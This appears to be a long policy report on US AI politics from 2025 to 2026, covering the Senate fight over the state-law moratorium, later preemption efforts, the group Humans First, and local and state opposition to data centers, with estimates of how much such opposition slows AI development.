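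Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had been one of the ban's most prominent critics in her party. She wanted to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a 2024 law against copying musicians' voices without permission, and state laws against child sexual abuse material. On Sunday, June 29, she and Cruz compromised on a five-year ban that would spare laws on children's safety and on performers' voices and likenesses. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cites a Politico report that Blackburn also hoped Cruz would help her Kids Online Safety Act through the Senate.

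At 9:55 that evening, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) published *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), which argued that the new text probably failed to protect the laws Blackburn cared about. The compromise listed those laws as examples of "generally applicable" laws, which states could keep enforcing. But a clause at the end of the list required that such laws not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The ELVIS Act would probably fail this condition. It exists because AI can imitate voices, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies.

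Supporters could reply that the condition applied only to the last item on the list, the common law that courts develop. Arnold and Bullock thought this unlikely, because a comma set the condition off from the whole list and because common law is too general to burden AI in particular. Even if a court disagreed, companies could probably sue to block each state law in the meantime. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* is more favorable to the compromise. It presents the new language as a few specific additions to exemptions that already covered consumer protection and civil rights law, though it acknowledges that critics worried about the closing clause.

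### Twenty-four hours in June

Much of what the public knows about the next day comes from Bannon and Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer who heads the Article III Project and is close to the Trump administration. Both had an interest in appearing powerful, so the source of each claim about that day matters.

| Time | What happened | On whose account |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, June 30, 8 a.m. | Davis calls the compromise "worse than the original" and asks Bannon for the first hour of *War Room* | Bannon, to Nguyen |
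| Later that morning | Bannon tells Blackburn by phone that his audience will support her if she refuses to compromise | Bannon; Blackburn's office denies that he persuaded her |
| During the day | Advocacy groups send the LawAI analysis to Senate leaders | Transformer |
| Day and night | 3,000 people contact their senators 9,000 times | Davis |
| About 2 p.m. | A technology lobbyist hears that Blackburn will try to remove the ban | The lobbyist's text message to Nguyen |
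| About 6 p.m. | Bannon announces on air that Blackburn will vote against the ban | The broadcast; Bannon says she had just told him |
| 8 p.m. | Blackburn says the ban "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" | Her own statement |
| 9 p.m. | Blackburn files an amendment to remove the ban, with the Democrat Maria Cantwell | Public record |
| Overnight | Davis urges Trump's staff to keep the president out of it | Davis |
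| Tuesday, July 1, after 4 a.m. | The Senate votes 99–1 | Public record |

Trump's silence probably mattered, because a public endorsement would have made it hard for Republicans to rebel. Cruz told reporters that Trump had privately called the compromise "a terrific agreement," according to WPLN, Nashville's public radio station. According to Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban*, Davis said he texted Trump urging him to stay neutral while Sacks, Cruz and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick pushed the other way. Trump never took a specific public position, and nobody outside the White House knows whether Davis was the reason.

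The final count greatly overstates the opposition. The amendment needed 51 votes. Democrats had 47, and Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Blackburn brought it to 50. When Susan Collins, a moderate Republican from Maine, signed on that night, the ban was very likely finished. Cruz then endorsed the amendment, and the remaining Republicans had nothing to gain by voting for a lost and unpopular cause. All of them followed him except Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just announced his retirement. The last 48 votes are therefore weak evidence of what Republican senators think of AI.

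### Who deserves the credit

Republican staffers and conservative technology lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis were entirely responsible for the ban's defeat. Jason Van Beek, who handles government affairs for the Future of Life Institute, a leading safety organization, also said that "it basically went down the way Mike Davis and Steve Bannon describe." His account is stronger evidence than Bannon's own because a safety group has little reason to give away credit it could claim, though he may have wanted to please new allies.

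IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives a different explanation. In its account, 130 organizations seem to have changed Blackburn's mind with a letter pointing out that the burden clause could doom state laws on children's safety. She backed out when Cruz wouldn't remove the clause. This fits her later comment about "problems with the language."

Shakeel Hashim, Transformer's editor, gives safety groups "a lot of credit" but doubts they won much. He names LawAI, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and Encode, a youth-led group that had sponsored SB 1047. He thinks Blackburn might have kept to the deal without their campaigning. But she had accepted the ban because she thought it would leave protections for children and musicians in place, and changed her mind only when she learned it might not. Hashim therefore calls the result a victory for "anti-tech groups." He bets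 that a ban covering only laws like SB 1047, which dealt with extreme risks, would have passed.

The case for the safety groups rests on preparation and timing. Encode had been working against the ban since the spring. In May it joined Common Sense Media (2025), a children's advocacy group, in leading 77 organizations that asked Congress to reject the ban. LawAI published its reading of the compromise ten hours before Davis's call to Bannon. Someone had to find the flaw in the compromise overnight for it to matter on Monday, and LawAI, which employs lawyers to study AI legislation, was well placed to do so. Davis told Bannon that morning that the compromise was worse than the original, a conclusion that a reader of LawAI's analysis might reach.

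Others could have found the flaw, however. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, made the same objection on Monday, and Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the exemptions "meaningless" because of the burden clause. Both may have taken the point from LawAI, but the clause was not hard to find. The safety groups may have saved the opposition several hours, which could have been decisive or irrelevant with the vote less than 24 hours away.

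The flaw and the phone calls probably reinforced each other. Blackburn needed a reason to abandon an agreement she had made the day before, and the burden clause gave her one that concerned her own priorities. She also needed to know that conservatives would defend her, and Bannon could promise that. Messages from her office would help show which mattered more. If her staff were already asking Cruz to change the clause before Bannon called, the legal analysis probably started the reversal. If Cruz had offered to delete the clause and she still refused, Bannon's audience would be the main cause. It would also help to know whether Davis had read the LawAI analysis by the time of his call.

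Hashim's bet is harder to settle, but the vote count narrowly supports it. Opponents of a ban needed four Republicans. Hawley and Paul would probably have opposed even a narrow one, and Woolf lists Ron Johnson of Wisconsin among the rebels too. Without Blackburn, opponents would still have been one vote short. Collins might have supplied that vote, though she joined only after Blackburn had changed sides. But the governors' states' rights argument applied to any ban, and some governors might have resisted a narrow one on principle.

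Almost nobody mentioned extinction in the public debate. Even Encode cited deepfake pornography and fraud against the elderly in its contribution to the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. That was sensible, because people who want to stop a bill can each object to a different part of it. To pass a law on frontier models, a majority would have to agree on what it should say, and the fight over the ban gave senators no practice at reaching that kind of agreement.

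In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (around September 2025), Leicht argues that the calls to senators worked because politicians believed the callers' anger was spontaneous. PauseAI also campaigned against the ban, but its contribution was tiny next to Bannon's. If safety organizations had spent the previous months building a populist movement on the right, Leicht writes, the ban's supporters could have dismissed the calls as funded by those organizations.

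The victory also hurt some of the people who won it. IAPP reported that committee leaders were frustrated with Blackburn and that two of her bills had become much less likely to advance: the Kids Online Safety Act and the NO FAKES Act, which would protect performers from digital replicas.

### The second attempt

By November 2025, Republicans were trying again to block the enforcement of state AI laws. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that they were offering colleagues new language to do so. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise and Cruz led the effort and hoped to attach the language to the annual defense bill.

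This time Trump spoke up, demanding "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" and telling Congress to put it in the defense bill or pass it separately. According to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, congressional Republicans persuaded him to hold back a draft executive order while they looked for a bill that could include the ban. In December they gave up on putting it in the defense bill. ARI celebrated the opposition, which it said came from well beyond the Republican Party.

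Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credits this defeat to the same mix of opponents as in July: child-safety groups, Bannon's wing of the right, safety advocates and left-wing politicians such as Sanders. They agreed only that Congress should not block state rules without replacing them with strong federal ones. Because Trump had publicly demanded the ban and still lost, his silence in July can't fully explain the first defeat. But the two fights are not fully comparable, because a defense bill ordinarily needs 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats could therefore have blocked the ban without any Republican rebels, and the populist right may have mattered less than it did in July.

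Trump then signed his December order against state AI laws. In it, he also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many state rules but not those on children's safety. The exemption shows that the White House had learned from the damage Blackburn's reversal did. If Congress passed such a law, child-safety groups could keep their state laws while AI safety advocates lost theirs, roughly as Hashim had imagined.

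### The founding of Humans First

The summer fight persuaded some safety advocates to look for conservative allies. In 2025 Joe Allen met Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, who run the Center for AI Safety. By Allen's account, they began discussing a new organization that summer. Allen supplied its name, Humans First, which he had been using as a slogan. He never believed that AI would destroy humanity, but he thought the warnings were compelling enough to build a movement on, even if exaggerated.

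Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* gives the fullest history of the group that became Humans First. Zhang and a colleague incorporated it in California in January 2026, and the Center for AI Safety gave it a loan. It launched in March as a nonpartisan organization with a left-wing coalition led by Alexander McCoy, a progressive organizer, and a right-wing coalition led by Amy Kremer, whom Steinhauser had recommended.

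Kremer had organized some of the first Tea Party protests in 2009 and later chaired a group that toured the country by bus. She founded several organizations to support Trump and helped arrange the rally in Washington on January 6, 2021. She took no part in the attack on the Capitol that followed. Steinhauser wanted her because she could bring large numbers of ordinary people to a protest. Her history also made it difficult for the White House to call her disloyal.

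Humans First stayed nonpartisan for about a month. In March, Allen shared a New York church hall with Jeremy Ornstein, a Humans First organizer who had come from the Sunrise Movement, a climate group opposed to Trump. In April, Humans First announced that it was now an organization of "grassroots conservatives," with Kremer as its chair. Kremer is quoted in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) as saying that left and right "operate in completely different ways" and don't share a vocabulary. According to Transformer, complaints from Trump's allies about the group's ties to effective altruism also seem to have played a significant part in the change. The left-wing half began to form its own organization. McCoy has since left, as has Allen, who disliked the partisan split.

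Kremer told the Examiner that she was alarmed by stories of chatbots manipulating children and helping adults to commit crimes or kill themselves. Her reasons for joining had little to do with the theory of superintelligence, and she told Transformer that she had first heard of effective altruism only a few months earlier. But in May 2026, more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, Kremer and Steinhauser, signed her group's letter urging the president to test and approve the most powerful models before their release, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Safety advocates had wanted this for years. On testing, the letter went further than SB 1047, which would have left it to the developers.

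It is less clear whether Humans First has a large membership. In June it announced a national day of protest against data centers for July 18, and Kremer compared the gap between elites and voters to the one that produced the Tea Party, according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026). Transformer reported from one of the protests, in Kenilworth, New Jersey, where more than 30 people of various political views turned out in heavy rain and wildfire smoke. Few knew much about Humans First beyond its name. Renee Spaziani, who helped organize the event, learned only that day, from a journalist, about Kremer's role in the January 6 rally. The anger in Kenilworth was real, but it came from residents who were already fighting a local data center.

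### Preemption in 2026

On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress its recommendations for a national AI law, including protections for children. Axios reported in May that most people in the White House still wanted light regulation and an end to most state AI laws.

The populists' letter arrived while Trump was considering an executive order on AI. Many people in Washington expected him to sign the order that week, but technology billionaires talked him out of it, according to Fortune (2026). In June he signed an order that asked companies to give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, but did not require the government approval that the letter's signers had asked for. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) notes that the order calls this access voluntary and disclaims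 any licensing requirement.

In Congress, the argument has moved from whether to override the states to what the states should get in return. On June 4, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

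This is the closest test so far of Hashim's bet, because SB 1047 contained the same kind of rules, on how companies develop AI. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates objected too, though it should have met little resistance if only safety advocates cared about such rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI." In Trahan's home state, Encode and ARI had joined Public Citizen and a local chapter of the progressive group Indivisible in a petition against preemption, which gathered more than 3,800 signatures.

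The opposition suggests that safety advocates would have had more allies in a fight over a narrow ban than Hashim expected, but it does not refute him. His bet concerned a Republican Senate in July 2025, before these groups had learned from two defeats to oppose preemption automatically. The opposition to the draft came mostly from the left, and some critics believed the draft would also affect ordinary consumer protections. It is still unclear whether Bannon's audience would call the Senate in large numbers over a ban limited to frontier models, when neither children nor musicians are at risk.

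As of early December 2026, Congress has passed neither a general ban on state AI laws nor a comprehensive AI law of its own. Members had introduced dozens of bills by September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). States can still write and enforce AI laws, though they face threats of lawsuits and lost funding. An executive order can direct federal officials but can't repeal a state's statute. EPIC has contested every federal move toward preemption since December 2025 and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

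Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks Democratic control could bring a federal standard. Trump would still have to sign one, and he has asked for preemption since 2025. Any agreement would therefore probably override some state laws in return for national rules, and each member of the coalition that defeated the ban in 2025 would have to decide which state laws it could give up.

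## Opposition to data centers as a way of restraining AI

A town council can refuse permission for a data center, even though it can't regulate how a company trains an AI model. People who dislike AI can therefore stop a small part of it near their homes without waiting for Congress. More than a hundred communities have adopted moratoria on data center construction, and legislators in at least 14 states have introduced bills for statewide ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *We've seen the data center hysterics before*. These campaigns are far larger than anything AI safety advocates have organized, and some advocates hope they will slow the development of frontier models. Whether they do depends mostly on what happens to a project after a town rejects it.

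### How Howell Township stopped a data center

In 2025 a developer wanted a zoning exemption from Howell Township, Michigan, to build a billion-dollar data center, reportedly for Meta. The planning commission's meetings normally draw about three people, according to its vice chair, Robert Spaulding, but so many came on September 23 that the commission had to move the meeting to a larger space.

More than a hundred people spoke against the plan, and almost two-thirds of the speakers mentioned water. One said the complex would destroy the area's rural nature. An organizer told a local newspaper that the opponents ranged from goths with nose rings to grandmothers with walkers. According to Understanding AI, the township adopted a six-month moratorium on data centers in November, and the developer later withdrew.

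The residents won without having to show that AI, or even data centers in general, did any harm. The developer needed an exception to the existing rules, so the township only had to delay granting one. Delay probably hurts a developer more than a town, because a customer who needs computers quickly may choose a site that will be ready sooner.

A richer or more determined developer can fight back in court. In Saline Township, also in Michigan, local officials voted against a $16 billion data center backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued the township, which has about 3,000 people, and won a settlement that let them build. Hill County approved the first data center moratorium in Texas in May 2026 but rescinded it a month later, after a developer sued for $100 million (Texas Tribune, 2026). Commissioners in nearby Hood County had twice voted down a moratorium after a state senator warned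 that they lacked the legal authority to impose one.

### Why the national counts differ

Two organizations keep the most widely quoted counts. Heatmap, a climate and energy publication, counts the projects that developers cancel after local opposition. Data Center Watch, a project of the research firm 10a Labs, counts those that opponents block or delay.

| Period | Heatmap: canceled | Data Center Watch: blocked or delayed |
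|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6 projects | – |
| 2025 | 25 projects | 48 projects worth $156 billion |
| January–March 2026 | More than 20 projects | 75 projects worth $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | – | 45 projects worth $68 billion |

Fortune (2026) lists the figures up to 2025 side by side. The 2026 figures come from Fortune, Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

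Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, found that opponents had blocked $18 billion of projects over two years and delayed another $46 billion. A delayed data center may still open, so the dollar totals are a better measure of the trouble developers are having than of the computing they have lost.

Most planned sites meet no organized resistance. In January 2026 activists or residents were contesting 99 of 770 planned data centers, according to Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'*, and Heatmap found that about 40% of projects facing sustained opposition are canceled. If that rate held for all 99, opponents would stop about 40 of the 770, or 5%. Part of the increase since 2024 comes from developers proposing more sites.

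The data center projects that get canceled are often weak ones. *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) observes that campaigns do best against early, speculative proposals that might never have gone ahead. Bloomberg reported that almost half of the American data centers planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation, partly for lack of electrical equipment. The research firm SemiAnalysis similarly objected that nearly all of the troubled projects had not yet started construction.

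The 25 projects that Heatmap counted in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts of electricity, according to Gizmodo (2026). SemiAnalysis counted more than 5 gigawatts under construction by the two largest cloud companies combined, excluding what other developers were building for them.

### The buildings or AI itself

Public opinion turned against data centers within a year. When Heatmap asked voters in 2025 whether they would support one near their home, 44% said yes and 42% said no. By May 2026, 71% were opposed, including 55% who were strongly opposed, Gizmodo reported. Gallup's March 2026 survey, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, also found 71% opposed, 48% strongly. In that survey, 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area, and opposition to nuclear plants has never passed 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

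Many commentators assume that the anger at data centers is too strong to be only about the buildings. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) calls data centers "the proxy for citizen feedback on AI itself" and cites the Vox headline "Americans don't know how to fight AI. So they're fighting data centers." If this is right, safety advocates already have a mass movement against AI and only need to give it better targets.

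Andy Masley, who writes about AI's environmental impact, disagrees. Masley worries about catastrophic AI risk and would have liked the Heatmap result to reflect the same worry. But in surveys about opponents' reasons, few people give any that a safety advocate would share. When Gallup let opponents answer in their own words in April, half mentioned the resources that data centers consume, with water and energy at 18% each. About a fifth mentioned traffic, land or other effects on local life, a similar share mentioned costs such as higher bills, and 16% mentioned pollution. Masley calculates that between 14% and 27% mentioned AI at all. The range is wide because Gallup reported general dislike of AI and specific concerns about it separately, and the same person could have given both.

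Changes in opinion over time also favor Masley's view. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition rose from 49% to 61% between spring and summer 2026. (The totals are lower than Gallup's, probably because respondents could say they neither supported nor opposed construction.) Over the same months, the share expecting AI to be bad for the country stayed at about 40%.

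The Annenberg survey also found that 29% of heavy AI users expect AI to hurt the country, compared with 54% of nonusers. Yet 60% of heavy users oppose a local data center, almost as many as the 64% of nonusers. If people opposed data centers mainly because they disliked AI, heavy users should be much less opposed than nonusers.

A weaker version of the proxy theory is still plausible. In polling that Masley cites, AI data centers are less popular than ordinary ones. Masley also thinks people with mixed feelings about AI have little reason to check whether the bad things they hear about data centers are true. Speakers at a planning hearing have reason to talk about water or noise even if they came because of AI, since a planning board can act on those concerns. This incentive can't explain the answers to Gallup, though, because survey respondents don't have to persuade a planning board.

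Most opponents also have no data center nearby. Fortune (2026) reports that a Milltown Partners survey of 6,872 registered voters found opposition nationwide, although only 8% lived near a data center. About half were concerned about the local environment, and a larger share cited household costs. These voters must have learned about data centers mainly from the news or from other people, as Masley suspects.

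To test how firm the opposition is, the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) surveyed more than 3,200 adults and asked those who did not support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% wanted more than $1 million. Answers to a hypothetical offer are unreliable, but a rebate can compensate for noise or a spoiled view but does nothing about the danger of an AI model. Many of these people resemble the coal plant's neighbors in the debate over artists' lawsuits, who might accept a payment and let the plant open.

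Some local campaigners fear AI itself. More than 800 groups in 49 states oppose about 1,500 planned data centers. Spotlight PA (2026) found that opponents in a single fight had reasons ranging from light pollution to existential fears. Safety advocates can recruit some of these campaigners, as PauseAI did in Boise, but they can't count all 71% as supporters.

### What is true about water and electricity

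According to Heatmap, water is the reason news reports cite most often for opposition to data centers, but it is the weaker of the two main complaints. Understanding AI points out that data centers use little water compared with factories, farms or leisure. Masley's chief example of misleading coverage is a *New York Times* article headlined "Their Water Taps Ran Dry When Meta Built Next Door." The article is about the effects of building the data center, but most readers would assume that the computers had used up the water.

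Data centers can cause a local water shortage even if they use little water nationally. The effect on a town depends on how much water a facility would draw, from which source, and what else relies on that source. Officials in Independence County, Arkansas, cited limits on the local supply when they imposed a moratorium on data centers through 2031, although no developer had proposed one there.

It is also unclear whether better information would change many minds. Masley at first cited a survey as showing that support rose 31 points once voters heard that a data center would recycle its water. He withdrew the claim after a reader noticed that 31% was the share of respondents who had become more supportive, by an unknown amount.

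The complaint about electricity has more merit. Data centers made up about 90% of the 474 gigawatts of new power requests in Texas in August 2026, according to Foley's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Not all of these projects will be built, but utilities have to plan for some of them. Studies cited by Fortune (2026) project that data centers will raise wholesale electricity costs by between 6% and 29% by the end of the decade. Wholesale power is only part of a household's bill, so the bill would rise by a smaller percentage.

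Households may also have to help pay for new power lines and plants. Indiana has a law meant to make data centers cover most of these costs, but the consumer group Citizens Action Coalition told Fortune (2025) that the first filing under it still left other customers with nearly 40% of them. The group also calculated that Indiana households paid 17.5% more for utilities in 2025 than a year earlier, though this doesn't show that data centers caused the whole increase.

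Politicians including Senator Elizabeth Warren have repeated the false claim that data centers raised electricity bills by 267%. Masley traces the number to a Bloomberg article, where it referred to the increase in wholesale prices at one point on the grid, near a New York nuclear plant that had recently closed. CBS News then presented it as an increase in what consumers pay, and PolitiFact corrected the error.

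### Maine, New York and Texas

Maine almost became the first state to halt construction of large data centers. On April 6, 2026, its House passed LD 307, which would have imposed a moratorium until November 2027 and created a council to evaluate new proposals. NYU Stern's *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026) predicted that the state Senate would pass the bill and Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, would sign it, but Mills vetoed it. According to Data Center Watch, Maine came within one House vote of imposing the moratorium.

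Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, imposed New York's one-year moratorium through an executive order, which needed no vote in the legislature. The state is meant to spend the year deciding on "consistent standards" for data centers, according to Ars Technica's *New York bans data center construction for a year, rattling AI industry* (2026). Trump criticized the order. *Will data center backlash decide the midterms?* (Mathis, 2026) cites a Politico report that some Democrats in Congress saw the issue as a bridge between moderates like Hochul and progressives like Senator Bernie Sanders. But the party's House and Senate leaders had not backed any specific restriction.

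Republican states have been cautious about using the word "moratorium" but have sometimes been open to the idea. On August 3 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas told the state's utility commission and grid operator to approve no more data centers until they had audited every project waiting for a grid connection. Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026) describes the order as a pause tied to the audit, short of a ban. Texas has far more planned data centers than Maine, so even a short pause there could affect more computing than a long ban in Maine.

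Pennsylvania is trying to bargain with developers. Governor Josh Shapiro offers faster permits and tax incentives to those that meet the state's conditions. The state House voted 134 to 68 in June to put the conditions into law, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026), but the Senate did not act.

These governors were responding to complaints about power, water and land, and the measures address those complaints. A company that meets New York's eventual standards could still train any model it liked in its data center.

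### How much delay a blocked site causes

Blocking a data center slows frontier AI only if the company would have used the computers to develop frontier models and can't put them somewhere else. Companies often can relocate them. After withdrawing a plan in Matthews, North Carolina, a developer proposed a similar data center about a hundred miles north, in Stokes County. Masley thinks the largest AI companies seldom fight local opposition because moving is easier. The Manhattan Institute's *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums* similarly argues that if one state refuses to build data centers, another will. Companies can also build abroad, and OpenAI has announced a gigawatt data center in the United Arab Emirates.

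Moving a project elsewhere gets harder as more places refuse data centers in advance. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a data center in a neighboring town across the border in Minnesota. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, and Harpersville, Alabama, adopted moratoria before receiving any application, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). The briefing also reports that 17 data center ballot measures had advanced by late September. But America will not run out of land soon, since by Masley's figures all the country's data center buildings in 2028 will cover about as much ground as Disney World.

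Power is scarcer than land, and that scarcity can make a local refusal either more or less effective at restraining AI. If a developer has secured a large supply of electricity at one site, losing that site may delay the project by years. But if the whole industry is waiting for the same transformers and turbines, a refusal in one county frees that equipment for a data center in another, and total computing capacity may hardly change.

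Most new data centers run finished models for customers. Masley estimates that companies train frontier models at perhaps a dozen campuses, and knows of no local campaign that has blocked such a campus. Blocking the other data centers makes AI slower and more expensive to use while training continues elsewhere. Masley considers this a bad trade for safety because the public would see less of what the newest models can do.

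Computing for customers and computing for research are linked, however. A company can move computers from one use to the other, and the money customers pay helps finance the next training run. A severe shortage of computing for everyday use would therefore eventually slow frontier development, but no state has come close to causing one.

According to Masley, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan estimates that a state that bans data centers for a year delays AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. The estimate assumes that companies build none of the blocked data centers elsewhere, so it probably overstates the delay.

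Ten hours is about 0.1% of a year. Masley doesn't report how Narayanan reached the figure, but multiplying three numbers could produce a similar one: the length of the ban, the share of new AI computing that the state would have housed, and how much progress slows for each percent of computing lost. The inputs below are illustrative.

| State's share of new computing | Slowdown for each 1% of computing lost | Share rebuilt elsewhere | Delay from a one-year ban |
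|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | None | 9 hours |
| 10% | 0.1% | None | Under 4 days |
| 10% | 1% | None | 5 weeks |
| 10% | 1% | 90% | Under 4 days |

A ban in Texas would matter more than one in Maine because Texas would otherwise have housed more of the computing. The effect would also be larger if AI progress depended heavily on new computing and less on better algorithms, or if the ban stopped a campus intended for training. The delay would take time to appear, because companies can keep using their existing data centers and finish those under construction. Even with generous assumptions, a ban in a single state is unlikely to give safety advocates more than a few extra weeks.

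### The Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill

A national ban would leave companies no other state to move to. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed one in the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. The bill would halt construction of every new data center above 20 megawatts, according to the Washington Examiner. New York's threshold is 50 megawatts, and one campus planned in Hutto, Texas, is 600 megawatts. The halt would not depend on an accident or a dangerous model.

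The ban would end once Congress passed further legislation that ensured AI is "safe and effective," shared out its economic gains and kept it from raising electricity or other utility prices. The bill would also require broad export controls on American AI technology, because a ban at home could otherwise push development to countries with weaker rules.

Transformer criticizes the bill for never defining "safe" or "effective." Gage found that each faction means something different by "safety," so without a definition, Congress could lift the ban after satisfying only one of them. It could also repeal the ban without passing anything else, as it can with any law.

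Transformer calls the export controls "at best a stopgap" because the bill contains no plan for an international treaty. The controls would also do little about computers that don't depend on American technology. By April 2026, Chinese companies were already supplying 41% of China's market for AI chips.

Some of the bill's opponents take its likely effect on AI more seriously than its supporters do. Koopman and Frazier write in *The problem with pausing data centers* that "pausing data centers is pausing AI," and they consider this a reason to reject the bill. This is an exaggeration, because companies could keep training models in existing data centers. But a long national ban would limit how fast they could add computing power, and the main objection to state bans doesn't apply to it. For this reason Masley, who expects little good from the rest of the backlash, says a national moratorium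 with strict export controls might possibly be good policy.

The bill has also drawn criticism from the left. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) calls blocking data centers a tempting shortcut that would not give the public control over how AI develops. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* supports a national pause but argues that any such law should explicitly let states and towns keep stricter rules. Without that clause, a federal bill written to restrain the industry could become another way to preempt state and local rules.

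Nobody expects the bill to pass soon. One professional forecaster put its chances at "less than zero." For now, it serves as a rallying point for a coalition in which safety advocates are a junior partner. It offers Howell Township's residents a break from construction and safety advocates a place in the negotiations over what comes next. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, did not endorse the bill but said its sponsors were getting at "the real concern people have."

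### Bargaining power

Campaigners can value a blocked data center even if it delays AI by only a few hours. In *The Guardian*, Astra Taylor and Saul Levin call the resistance a "critical new front in the fight against tech-enabled authoritarianism" (quoted in The Week's *Will the data center backlash halt AI’s advance?*). In their view, a fight over land use can also be a fight against tech companies' wider power. Ordinary people have no say in whether Anthropic releases a new version of Claude, but they can speak at a city council meeting about a site that an AI company needs. If enough councils reject such sites, the industry has a reason to negotiate.

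OpenAI and Microsoft have pledged to cover the energy costs of their data centers, and Nvidia, Amazon and Google have announced ways to cut water use. These offers are some evidence that local pressure works, but they address local complaints. A town that wins cheaper electricity has no obvious reason to hold out for safety tests on frontier models, which most of its residents never asked for. The bargaining power would help safety advocates only if a body with wider aims, such as a state legislature or Congress, did the bargaining.

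Masley worries that data center moratoria could make rules for frontier models harder to pass. He suspects that voters would see a candidate who wants to ban data centers as tougher on the industry than one who wants strict regulation of AI models. A politician who backs a moratorium may satisfy the public's wish for action on AI, and legislators might then consider a second bill, on frontier models, unnecessary.

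Schneier and Sanders share the concern about attention, although they think the AI companies' talk of catastrophic risk is mostly marketing. They suspect the companies would rather argue about construction than about how people use AI products or how much power the companies have. American firms spend about three-quarters of a trillion dollars on data centers in a year, so the companies can withstand the loss of many proposals.

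Masley admits he is unsure about this, and the surveys give him little support so far. Between the spring and summer of 2026, opposition to data centers rose by 12 points in the Annenberg survey, but the share who said the government was doing too little to regulate AI stayed at about two-thirds, so the fight over data centers had neither reduced nor increased voters' demand for regulation. But Masley's prediction is about what happens after politicians have acted, and New York's moratorium came only in the last week of that survey. Voting records would test the prediction better, by showing whether legislators who supported a moratorium became less willing to support rules for frontier models afterward.

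## What safety advocates gain and lose in a broad coalition

AI safety advocates have worked beside actors, Tea Party veterans and opponents of data centers, usually on one bill or campaign at a time. Some now want a lasting popular movement that includes everyone with a complaint against AI companies, while others think this would be a serious mistake. Both sides accept that a movement built only on the fear of extinction would be small. They disagree about whether people who join over power bills or chatbots would come to support rules for frontier models, or whether the safety advocates would end up campaigning for cheaper electricity.

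### The case against a movement

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, made the fullest case against a popular AI safety movement in September 2025, when PauseAI's campaigns were growing and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares were about to publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his view, arguments about loss of control had appeared on magazine covers for years without catching on as a political platform. He concluded that a movement would have to recruit people through their worries about jobs, the environment or inequality, or through their dislike of technology companies.

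Such a movement needs a stable demand, and Leicht thinks safety advocates can't supply one. The rules that would help depend on how good Chinese models are, how companies divide their computing between training models and running them, and which stage of training adds the most capability, all of which keep changing. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would now have an unworkable demand, as PauseAI's original treaty proposal shows. A small group of experts can quickly drop an outdated proposal, but people who joined a movement because of it may feel betrayed.

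Leicht also argues that nobody can see progress on AI safety, because a fall in the risk of extinction can't be measured. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can move from seat belts to speed limits and show their members why. Some apparent victories on AI could even do harm. If companies stopped releasing their most advanced models and used them only internally, protesters might celebrate, but outsiders would find it harder to learn what those models could do.

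Leicht expects other causes to capture the movement if it lacks a stable demand or visible progress. Members can tell whether a data center opened or a utility bill went up, so they organize around these issues. Politicians can then easily satisfy them by passing a law that answers the public's wish for AI regulation but does little about catastrophic risk.

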